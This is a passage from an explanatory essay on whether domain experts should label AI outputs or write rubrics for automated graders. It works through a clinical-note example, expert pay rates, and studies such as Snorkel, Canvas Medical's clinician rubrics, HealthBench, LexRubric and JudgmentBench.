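# Should domain experts label AI outputs or write the rubrics that grade them?

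## What domain experts do when AI systems are tested and trained

An AI evaluation is a test of how well an AI system does a given kind of work. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a system is good enough to release and to compare one version with the next. They can also use the scores to train the system. A computer can mark some tests, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but most professional work has no answer key. Two competent physicians can write notes on the same consultation that differ in wording and length, and both may be good, so someone who knows medicine has to judge them.

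A domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of the field, such as a physician or a lawyer, as opposed to the engineer who builds the system or the test. Experts have limited time, which they can divide among judging the system's outputs one at a time, writing criteria that a machine then applies, and checking criteria and grades that a machine has produced.

### One clinical note, judged and graded

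Suppose a physician has agreed to spend 100 hours helping a team test an assistant for clinical notes. The assistant is a language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. It drafts the note for the patient's record from a transcript of the consultation. In one consultation, a 58-year-old woman has had a dry cough for three weeks and says she stopped taking lisinopril, her blood-pressure tablet, two weeks ago. Draft A of the note is accurate and complete except for one line, which lists lisinopril as a current medication. This error is more serious than it looks to a layperson, because lisinopril can cause a dry cough.

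The physician reads the transcript and the draft and marks the draft as unacceptable. Her verdict is a label, an expert's judgement of an output. A label may be right or wrong, a score, or a choice between two outputs. Suppose she also sees draft B, which gets the lisinopril right but leaves out the patient's smoking history and the advice on when to come back. She says that B is better than A. This label is a pairwise preference, and comparative judgement is a method for building a ranking from many such preferences. She doesn't have to explain either label, and she can react to anything she notices, including faults nobody had thought to ask about. But each label applies only to the output she judged. If each one takes her six minutes, she can produce 1,000 in 100 hours, and when the engineers change the assistant, its new drafts have no labels.

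She could instead write a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which someone or something scores an output. A criterion is one item on the list, and ideally the grader can settle it with a yes or a no. For this consultation she might write four:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note records that the patient has stopped lisinopril | 4 | no | yes |
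| Every examination finding in the note appears in the transcript | 3 | yes | yes |
| The note records the patient's smoking history | 2 | yes | no |
| The plan tells the patient when to come back | 1 | yes | no |

The score is the weight of the criteria that the output meets, divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of each criterion, and m is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it does not. Draft A scores (0 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.6 and draft B scores (4 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.7, which matches the physician's own preference. The match depends on the weights. If all four criteria counted equally, A would score 0.75 despite its false medication list, and B would score 0.5. The weights therefore express much of her medical judgement, which would be lost if an engineer copied the criteria and guessed the weights.

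This rubric is task-specific because it names one patient's tablet. A general rubric for clinical notes would need a looser first criterion, such as "the medication list matches what the patient said", and the grader would have to work out what that means in each consultation. The physician writes a general rubric only once, but has to write a new task-specific rubric for every case in the test.

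Either way, the physician doesn't have to do the grading. An automated grader is a language model that applies a rubric, or compares outputs, in place of a person. Given a draft and the four criteria, it returns four answers, and it can grade thousands of drafts without taking any more of her time. Whether this saves more hours than she spent writing depends on how many drafts there are to grade. The team still has to check that the grader gives the answers she would have given, so she labels a sample of notes herself, and the team compares the grader's answers with these gold labels. The usual measure is rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, two judges give the same verdict on the same output. The judges may be the physician and the grader, or two physicians. It would be odd to require the grader to match one physician more closely than a second physician does.

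The last term, reward, is the score used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers let a model produce many outputs and adjust it so that higher-scoring ones become more likely. A rubric score such as draft A's 0.6 can serve directly as the reward, though this use places greater demands on a rubric than testing does. Labels can also supply the reward, typically through a second model that learns from the experts' preferences to predict which output they would choose.

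### Why the judgement has to come from people

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, is a version of "You Could Be Next", a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine whose reporter interviewed more than 30 people in the training-data industry. It reports that models became truly useful for programming because a computer can check whether code compiles and produces the right output, which lets a model learn by trial and error. According to the article, there is no objective test for whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have tried to create such tests by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict, comprehensive criteria for good work.

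Much of that money passes through Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a recruitment platform and now hires professionals to produce training data and evaluations for AI developers. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI developers need rubrics more than raw text, though he has a commercial interest in that view because Mercor sells rubrics. In a later company announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that professional work depends on knowing both how a task gets done and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and quality bar. Any competent physician can say that a medication list in the clinical notes is wrong, but an outside platform can't supply the hospital's own staff, who are the only people who know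 what its departments expect a note to contain.

Some tasks are hard to train a model on even with experts' help. Mercor once hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), Foody explains that this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny, so a developer would need experts on the humour of each place. When qualified people disagree, a rubric sets one group's taste as the standard, while a set of labels averages the tastes of several groups. Experts agree more in medicine than in comedy, though not on every question.

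Experts have so far built tests for only a small part of professional work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public collections of test tasks with the 923 occupations in the US government's classification. It finds that 208 occupations have at least one task covered by five or more test prompts, including 5 of the 7 legal occupations and 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor benefits from a large gap and chose which collections to include, leaving out, for example, tests that current models have already mastered. The map is therefore better evidence that coverage varies between fields than of the exact shortfall.

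### How the work runs in practice

Gold profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now trains models through Mercor. She asks a model questions drawn from cases she has seen, sometimes as a worried parent would ask them and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. When she finds an answer misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. Mercor's experts also grade responses using a rubric they wrote after consulting colleagues in their field, and the grades are used to train the model. Fortune (2026) describes the same routine for financial memos and legal briefs. The same expert may therefore both write rubrics and apply them, so in practice the choice is how much of each to have experts do.

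Large projects divide the work among different people. In the feature in 凤凰网, some people write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, some use them to judge a chatbot's answers, and others write the ideal answer to fit a rubric. (The trade calls that ideal answer a "golden output", which is different from a gold label, a verdict on an answer.) Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida whom El Cronista interviews in *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, works in a team of 40, where she uses fictional cases to write instructions for a model. A separate team reviews the model's output.

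Clients sometimes want only problems that the model still gets wrong, and these take a long time to find. The feature follows a retail specialist whose job was to stump a model with requests for inventory dashboards. Managers cut her time for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her work and asked two chatbots how to make her prompts harder. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carries, that the company had also caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. This is a serious problem for buyers, because gold labels from a chatbot cannot show where an automated grader departs from expert judgement, and the buyer has paid the expert's rate for them.

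### What an expert's hour costs

Nearly all the public pay figures are advertised rates, and many come from the companies that do the hiring. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, lists Mercor's rates as $110 to $250 an hour for physicians, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance specialists. Mercor's page for experts gives an average of $111 across all fields, while Foody puts it at around $125. An ordinary AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to salary data compiled by Mercor. At Mercor's rates, the physician's 100 hours would cost the team between $11,000 and $25,000, before any markup the platform adds.

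Rarer specialists are paid more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to a Bloomberg report that PYMNTS relays in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Such headline rates are a poor guide to ordinary pay. The job board AITraining.jobs tracks the public listings of many platforms in *The AI Training Rate Card*. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rates it found for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour at one platform to $180 at another, and those for law ranged from $20 to $141. Part of the spread must come from the mix of jobs, since nurses and surgeons fall under the same heading. Pay can also fall once the work begins. Nearly all the workers in the 凤凰网 feature who had dealt with Mercor described projects on which the demands grew while the time allowed and the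 pay shrank.

The number of experts depends on who is counted. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint. Foody later told Fast Company, in an interview cited by Dagens PS, that the network held more than 100,000 people, and by November 2026 he was claiming more than five million experts who get paid to train models. Those five million are very unlikely to all be working. Dagens PS also cites Mercor's statement that it pays out over $4 million a day, which at $111 an hour covers about 36,000 hours of work, or under half a minute a day for each of five million people. The payout figure is somewhat older than the claim, but no plausible growth would close the gap.

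Foody says that demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can deliver. This is a seller's estimate, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. It also seems at odds with the feature's accounts of writers who waited weeks for a project and then raced one another for the few tasks available, though both can be true if the shortage is in particular fields. Mercor has plenty of applicants overall, and Bianet notes in *Humans in the machine* that it claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. Practising clinicians are harder to recruit because they already have jobs. El Cronista mentions Melania Poonacha, a hospital physician in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about 10 more for Mercor on her days off. At her pace, the 100 hours of the running example would take ten weeks, and a higher fee would not free up much more time.

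### Three uses for the same hours

People disagree about how the physician should spend her 100 hours. Some say she should write rubrics, because a criterion she has written can be applied to every later draft without her. Others say she should judge outputs, because she can recognise a bad note more reliably than she can list in advance everything that would make a note bad. A third group would have her check what models write. A language model proposes the criteria (a model-written rubric) and an automated grader applies them, while the physician corrects the criteria and checks a sample of the grades against her own.

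## The case for having experts write rubrics

People who want the physician to spend her 100 hours on rubrics argue that a rubric can be reused to grade later drafts for the same consultation, whereas a label applies to only one draft. Engineers change their systems often, and each change produces a new batch of drafts to grade, so an hour of writing rubrics yields more grades than an hour of labelling.

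This argument assumes that a grader using the physician's rubric reaches the same verdicts she would have reached. The extra verdicts are only worth having if that is true. Suppose the next version of the assistant writes a draft C that meets all four of her criteria for the woman with the cough, but also records a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned. Draft C gets a perfect score, though the physician would reject it at a glance. Her criteria don't cover allergies because she wrote them with drafts A and B in front of her, and neither contained that error.

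Labels can be reused too, by training a second model to predict the physician's choices, but that model has to infer from examples the criteria she could have stated directly. A rubric is also easier to revise. If the hospital decides that notes must record the patient's occupation, the physician adds one criterion, whereas with labels she has to review the drafts again.

### An early test of rules against labels

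Engineers made the reuse argument well before language models could apply a rubric. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) observed in *Snorkel* that projects often change their category definitions midway, which forces experts to label the data again. Their software, Snorkel, has experts write labelling functions instead, which are short programs that either label an item or abstain. For example, to find sentences in medical papers that say a chemical causes a disease, an expert might write a function that returns "true" when the word "causes" appears between the chemical's name and the disease's name.

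Each labeling function is crude, and several will contradict one another. Snorkel estimates how accurate each function is from where the functions agree and disagree, without needing the correct answers, and combines their votes into a probability for each item. It then uses those probabilities to train a model that can label items none of the functions covers.

Ratner and colleagues report that subject experts in a user study built models 2.8 times faster by writing labelling functions, and that these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. A later version of *Snorkel* gives a fuller account, which makes this weaker evidence about experts than it sounds. The team invited 15 researchers with backgrounds such as bioinformatics and clinical informatics to a workshop, but their task was to find pairs of spouses in text. They had 2.5 hours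 to write functions during a seven-hour day of instruction, and 7 divided by 2.5 is 2.8. The paper gives results for 14 of them. The hand labels came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team drew 15 random samples of 2,500 labels, each representing about seven hours of work at ten seconds a label.

The models built from functions had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models built from hand labels. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.) Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the hand-labelled models. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. They wrote a median of ten functions, most of them about two lines long.

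Neither group in this comparison used professional knowledge, since biomedical researchers wrote rules about marriage and crowd workers supplied the labels. So for a simple reading task, a short period of rule writing can outdo a day of labelling. In medicine, the advantage of writing rules could be larger or smaller. A physician needs far more than ten seconds to judge a note, which favours rules, but she will also find it harder to say what makes a note good than what makes two people spouses.

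A separate experiment in *Snorkel* measures the effect of reusing rules. The team kept the labelling functions for a health-records task fixed and raised the number of documents from 100 to 50,000, and F1 rose by 8.1 points. With hand labelling, someone would have had to read the extra documents.

Later work cast doubt on how much the rules contribute. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found that methods of this kind depend on a small set of clean, correct labels for tuning, and that simply training on those labels uses them more efficiently. Doing so removed most of the elaborate methods' advantage, even with only five clean labels per category. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) makes the same comparison on more realistic tasks, counting written rules as useful only if they beat a model trained on the clean labels alone. Teams that use rubrics could adopt this standard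 too. They already need gold labels to check the grader, so they could test whether it does as well with those labels as examples and no rubric.

### Twenty clinicians and 823 cases

Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that makes software for electronic health records, has tested the argument with practising clinicians. Its assistant, Hyperscribe, turns the audio of a consultation into structured entries in the patient's chart, a job similar to that of the assistant in the running example. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases. Of these, 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients, and the other 87 were synthetic. Each case consists of a stretch of conversation (median length 419 words) and the patient's record up to that point.

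Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the record, compared three to five notes written by different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. Each clinician then wrote a task-specific rubric, typically with five weighted criteria, starting from either a blank page or a rubric prefilled from the case material. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the chart already contained. The scoring formula is the same as in the running example, except that the automated grader can give partial credit for a criterion.

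Each rubric then had to pass an acceptance test. The grader used it to score the clinician's best and worst notes three times each, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. For example, if the best note scored 88, 90 and 91 and the worst scored 40, 55 and 62, the rubric would pass, because 88 is higher than 62. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the team used 1,646 of those, two for each case.

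Clinicians had just picked the best and worst notes, and nearly half of the rubrics they wrote to capture that choice did not reliably reproduce it, even though those two notes were the furthest apart. Such a test is worth running because it caught those rubrics.

Passing the test shows only that a rubric can account for a choice its author has already made, because the clinicians had seen both notes before they wrote their criteria. It doesn't show whether the rubric would predict her choice among notes she has never seen. Among the rubrics in use, the best note outscored the worst by a median of 83 points, but the test had already removed every rubric without a gap. Shah and colleagues report no new clinician judgements of the later notes to compare with the rubric scores. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and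 colleagues, 2026), quotes a reviewer who sometimes felt she was finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring. A criterion of that sort would pass the test and then mislead the grader on the next batch.

In return, the team got about 57,600 notes graded. It tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, each of which wrote ten notes per case. The first four versions differed in their prompts, their data formats and how they split up the task, but their median scores all fell between 83% and 84%. Engineers could see that these redesigns had made no measurable difference, without asking a clinician to read the roughly 33,000 notes those versions wrote. The fifth version, which used newer language models, reached a median of 95%. The sixth passed simpler steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20% to 30%, and its median score did not fall.

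User feedback improved along with the scores. Shah and colleagues collected 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the share reporting errors fell from 79% in the first month to 30% in the last. The sample is small and comes from early adopters, and about a fifth of the comments were about things like the pause button, which no rubric for notes would cover.

All these results come from people with a stake in them. Four of the authors developed Hyperscribe as employees or contractors of Canvas Medical, which also paid for the clinicians' work. Five of the clinicians who evaluated the notes are also authors. The authors tested one product in one health-record system. They have prepared the cases and rubrics for public release, which would let outsiders repeat the grading.

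### Whose judgement a rubric reproduces

Two clinicians wrote rubrics for each case, which also lets us see how much the choice of clinician matters. OpenAI's o3, a language model, wrote a third rubric for every case from the same material. Each rubric produced a ranking of a version's ten notes for a case, and the team compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rankings agree on 32 pairs and disagree on 13.

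| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau, clinician and clinician | Tau, clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured data format | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by note section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
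| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, a clinician's rubric agreed better with another clinician's than with the model's, but for the last three it agreed with the model's at least as well. The model's apparent progress is partly due to scores bunching near the maximum. From the fifth version on, at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, and a rubric could not rank the notes it gave full marks. Many of the remaining scores were close together. When the grader scored the same note twice with a clinician's rubric, the results usually matched, but for about one note in twenty they differed by eight points or more, which is enough to reverse the order of two notes a few points apart. These conditions make two clinicians' rubrics agree less, even if both clinicians are as careful as before.

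Bunching should also have lowered agreement with the model's rubrics, but it didn't. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's rubrics improving. That is hard to accept because o3 wrote one rubric per case and the team appears to have used the same 823 rubrics throughout, in which case only the notes changed. The later notes may have differed mainly in completeness and repetition, which every rubric had to cover, and this would have reduced disagreement between rubrics. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and we can't tell from the table alone how good model-written rubrics are.

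The column for two clinicians matters more for the reuse argument. Even among the early notes, which differed plainly in quality, the two clinicians' rubrics ranked roughly a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. Among the later notes, they did so for about three in ten (again ignoring ties). A team that pays for one rubric per case therefore applies one clinician's standard thousands of times. Some of the disagreement must reflect real differences of opinion between the clinicians, and some must have come from how they wrote their criteria or how the grader applied them. Separating these would have required both clinicians to rank the same ten notes by hand.

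### When the rubrics pay for themselves

The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months, including their training. That averages 17.7 minutes for each of the 3,108 accepted rubrics (the count in the paper's cost section; it gives 3,060 elsewhere), or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The model's rubrics cost about $0.02 each, or $14 for the whole set. The $29.50 is a low estimate, since 17.7 minutes would cost between $33 and $74 at the rates Mercor advertises for physicians. The team also used only about half of the accepted rubrics, and dividing the 919 hours among only those gives 33.5 minutes each.

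Whether this is a good use of time depends on how many outputs there are to grade. Suppose that

- m is the number of outputs to grade for each case,
- r is the time it takes to write the rubric or rubrics for a case,
- j is the time an expert needs to judge one output directly, and
- g is the number of gold labels per case that the team needs to check the grader.

Judging everything by hand takes m × j minutes per case. The rubric route takes r minutes of writing and g × j minutes of labelling. Rubrics save time when

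m × j > r + g × j

and dividing both sides by j gives

m > r/j + g

For Canvas Medical, r is 35.4 minutes if one counts two rubrics per case at 17.7 minutes each. It is 67 minutes if one charges all 919 hours to the 823 cases, including the time that went into accepted rubrics the team never used. The study gives no time for judging a note without writing a rubric, so j has to come from elsewhere. Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two documents in an experiment by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*. Physicians took about ten minutes to score a summary of a patient's earlier visits on a nine-item questionnaire, according to Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. Neither figure fits exactly. The lawyers' choice covers two outputs and yields only a preference, and a summary of several visits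 takes longer to check than a note on a short conversation. With no gold labels (g = 0), the thresholds are:

| Time to judge one output | Outputs per case to break even, r = 35.4 min | Outputs per case to break even, r = 67 min |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 minutes (lawyers choosing between two) | 18 | 35 |
| 6 minutes (the physician in the running example) | 6 | 11 |
| 10 minutes (physicians scoring summaries) | 3.5 | 7 |

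The study scored 70 notes per case, well above every figure in the table. Judging all of them by hand would have taken about 1,800 hours at the lawyers' pace or 9,600 at the physicians', compared with the 919 hours the clinicians spent. Each gold label per case raises the threshold by one note. If clinicians had also judged one fresh note per case from each of the seven versions, g would be 7 and the threshold would rise from 18 to 25. The study's margin leaves room for a good deal of checking, so the lack of any on the later notes is harder to excuse.

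The formula treats m as fixed, but a team chooses m partly based on the cost of grading. Machine scoring for the whole study cost about $10,000, or 17 cents a note, so ten notes per case per version was affordable. A team that had to pay clinicians for every verdict would probably have judged only one, which makes m equal to 7. Seven outputs are too few to justify writing rubrics at the lawyers' pace. They are enough at the physicians' pace, but only just if all 919 hours are counted as time spent on the rubrics. The team could also have judged a random sample of 100 cases instead of all 823. Extra notes have some value, because a fault that appears in one note out of ten is easy to miss when only one is judged. But much of the saving comes from verdicts that no team would have paid clinicians to give.

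The physician with 100 hours can work out which method will take less time before she starts. Suppose her test has 100 consultations and she labels one draft of each whenever the engineers release a new version. At six minutes a label, each version takes her ten hours. Writing two rubrics for every consultation with a colleague, at the Canvas clinicians' pace, would take 59 hours of their combined time, so rubrics save time from the sixth version on. If the engineers plan ten versions, rubrics leave 41 hours for checking the grader. If they plan three, she should label the drafts instead. Rubric writing may also get faster with practice, as half of the Canvas clinicians said it did for them.

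The more cases a general rubric serves, the closer r gets to zero for each one, until nearly all the remaining cost is checking. Shah and colleagues reject a general rubric because, they argue, the right content of a note depends on the patient. They cite an emergency-department study in which raters using a general questionnaire hardly agreed. But Croxford and colleagues used a newer questionnaire from the same family, designed for AI-written summaries, and its physician raters had agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A team would be sensible to try a general rubric on a few dozen outputs before it pays experts to write one for every case.

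### Rubrics that other teams can use

A published rubric can save time for people who didn't help write it, and some expert-written collections are worth their cost only if other people use them. For *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid legal experts to write reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions about Chinese law. Three experts worked on each question, and each was paid $44.10 to $73.50 per question. The total was about $154,000, or $177 a question. The finished test has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, an average of 19 per question.

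The team dropped the other questions after a quality check that resembles the Canvas acceptance test but uses a different standard. Three language models of different sizes answered each question, and the team flagged a rubric if its scores clearly contradicted the expected order or failed to separate good answers from poor ones. An AI tool proposed repairs, legal experts reviewed them, and the team dropped questions whose rubrics still separated the answers poorly. The check assumes that larger models give better answers, so a correct rubric would look faulty if a small model happened to answer a question best.

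Chen and colleagues then graded 18 models automatically. To check the grader, three legal experts applied the rubrics to six models' answers on 50 questions. They agreed with the grader on 79% of criteria and, on average, ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order. Each expert cost about $1.50 per question, or 25 cents an answer. At that price, grading all 18 models' answers to a question would have cost $4.50, and an expert would have to grade about 700 answers to match the $177 spent on the rubric and reference answer. The price is suspiciously low, since $1.50 covered some 114 separate verdicts on legal text, and these experts already had the rubric to work from. Even if careful grading cost ten times as much, the break-even point would be about 70 answers per question. One round of 18 models falls well short of that, but a public test that other developers run on their own models could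 pass it quickly.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known example of expert-written rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical test, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for saying something harmful. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are reused across many.

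Physicians also supplied gold labels, giving 60,896 verdicts on whether particular responses met the shared consensus criteria. That is more than the number of criteria in the whole test. A team can use these verdicts to measure how well its own grader agrees with physicians on the consensus criteria, but not to directly check its grading on the far more numerous criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

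Researchers have since applied the rubrics to a product that the physicians were not looking at when they wrote them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) grades 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions, which are summaries that Google shows above search results. GPT-4.1 checked 41,180 criteria, one at a time, with HealthBench's original instructions. Getting new labels for this many overviews would be hard. At six minutes each, a physician would need almost 350 hours to judge them all once.

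The researchers had to make further decisions to apply the criteria to search summaries. Many of the criteria concern whether an answer sends the user to a doctor or an emergency department, which may be a clearer requirement for a chatbot answering a worried patient than for a search summary. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis without the referral criteria, which they identified by keywords such as "call 911". This left 247 overviews with no criteria on accuracy or completeness, so the researchers had to exclude those overviews from the second analysis.

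## The case for having experts judge outputs directly

People who want the physician to judge notes herself can point to the invented penicillin allergy in draft C, which her rubric missed. They argue that experts recognise good work more reliably than they can specify it, because much of what an experienced physician or lawyer looks for comes to mind only when she sees it done badly. They also say choosing the better of two outputs is easier and faster than scoring one.

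### How comparisons become a ranking

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people are better at comparing two things than at giving either an absolute value. In his model, a reader's impression of the same note varies a little each time, and the reader picks whichever of two notes seems better at that moment. Readers will often disagree about notes that are close in quality, but nearly all will pick the same one when the notes are far apart. How often one note beats another therefore shows how far apart they are, even though nobody has scored either. Differences in strictness between readers don't matter, because a physician who dislikes both notes still has to say which is better.

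The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns this idea into a formula. Each output i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Only the differences between strengths matter, so by convention the strengths add up to zero. A computer searches for the strengths that make the judges' choices most likely.

Suppose 15 physicians compare the three drafts of the note on the woman with the cough. Ten prefer B to A, ten prefer A to C, and twelve prefer B to C. The best-fitting strengths are 0.69 for B, 0 for A and −0.69 for C. Since exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(−0.69) is about 0.5, B should beat C with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, which matches the 12 out of 15 physicians who preferred it. The model would have predicted the same 0.8 if nobody had compared B with C, because the odds of B beating A and of A beating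 C are each two to one, and multiplying them gives four to one. A team can therefore rank many outputs without judging every pair.

In this invented example, draft C comes last, though it got full marks on the rubric. But the strengths only compare the drafts with each other, so they would look the same even if all three were unfit for a patient's record.

### What examiners learned from comparing essays

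Schools and exam boards had experts judge work directly well before AI developers did. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) writes that marking is little more than two centuries old and that universities adopted it mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates. He presents comparing pieces of work as a return to the holistic judgement that he assumes came before marking. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare geography essays in pairs. The resulting ranking of 564 essays had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error. Whitehouse and Pollitt recommend the method especially for work whose merits are hard to describe in a mark scheme.

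Later researchers considered such figures too optimistic. The software in that experiment was adaptive, choosing new pairs based on earlier judgements, and critics argued that this can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that reliability varied widely and depended on the number of comparisons. A reliability of 0.70 took at least ten comparisons for each piece of work. A team can check its own ranking by splitting the judges into two groups and seeing whether both produce the same order, which *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies) describes as one of two measures in common use.

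Reliability measures only whether other judges would produce the same ranking. If all the teachers had been impressed by neat paragraphs, they would have agreed with one another and still ranked the essays badly.

### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

JudgmentBench, the source of the lawyers' timings in the break-even table, is the most direct comparison of the two methods in a profession. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks that former law-firm attorneys wrote for Harvey, a legal AI company. In one task, the lawyer drafts an email telling a client what it may not do between signing and closing a deal. Each task came with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria written by legal experts.

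No answer key could establish which of two legal memos was better, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, write answers that were meant to differ in quality. The prompt listed analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance, and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience thought the differences realistically imitated how junior lawyers' work varies.

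The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years in practice. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so nobody judged the same task both ways. In the comparisons, they could not declare a tie and were told to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss". The team collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

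| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that match the built-in order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling, average over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time for each judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The top row shows the win rate. For rubrics, this is the share of pairs in which the answer from the higher level scored higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The methods differ by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 6.7 to 18.6).

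For the middle row, the team pooled all the judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels, using the Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. It then compared each ranking with the built-in order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders. With only three levels, reversing any pair lowers the correlation by at least 0.5, so an average of 0.908 over 30 tasks means the comparisons produced the wrong order in at most five tasks.

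### How a small edge becomes a large one

Lawyers were only moderately better at comparing than at scoring, yet the pooled rankings were almost perfect for one method and almost random for the other. Most of that contrast comes from pooling. The 1,530 preferences cover 90 pairs of levels, three for each task, which makes 17 judgements per pair. If each judgement is right with probability p, independently of the rest, a majority of the 17 is right with probability

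P(majority right) = Σ C(17, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 17

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgements out of 17. This gives 93% for p = 0.669 and 64% for p = 0.542. The real results were close to both figures. After pooling, comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order, and rubric scores 57%.

The calculation assumes that the lawyers made mistakes independently, which seems about right for the comparisons. Two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time should agree 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of the time, and lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time. But the design helped make their mistakes independent, because each level had 50 answers and two lawyers almost never saw the same pair. If 17 lawyers had all read the same two memos, a polished opening in one could have misled most of them.

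Rubric errors are less likely to be independent because everyone uses the same criteria. If a criterion rewards the wrong thing, every lawyer who applies it correctly makes the same error, so adding lawyers doesn't help. Even if the errors were independent, a team would need roughly 300 rubric scores for each level to match 17 comparisons.

Pooling makes any method that beats chance look more accurate than it is. As Yang and colleagues note, judges who are right only 51% of the time would produce a near-perfect ranking if there were enough of them. Reaching 93% would take about 5,500 judgements for each pair. A team that wants to know which version of its assistant writes better notes still needs a pooled ranking. For a decision about one note, the win rate is the better guide, and one comparison in three went against the built-in order.

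### Were the lawyers choosing the longer answer?

A language model told to be more thorough writes more. In the original comparisons, the higher-level answer was the longer one 99.3% of the time, and a typical "excellent" answer was twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Always picking the longer answer would therefore have matched the built-in order far better than the lawyers' choices did.

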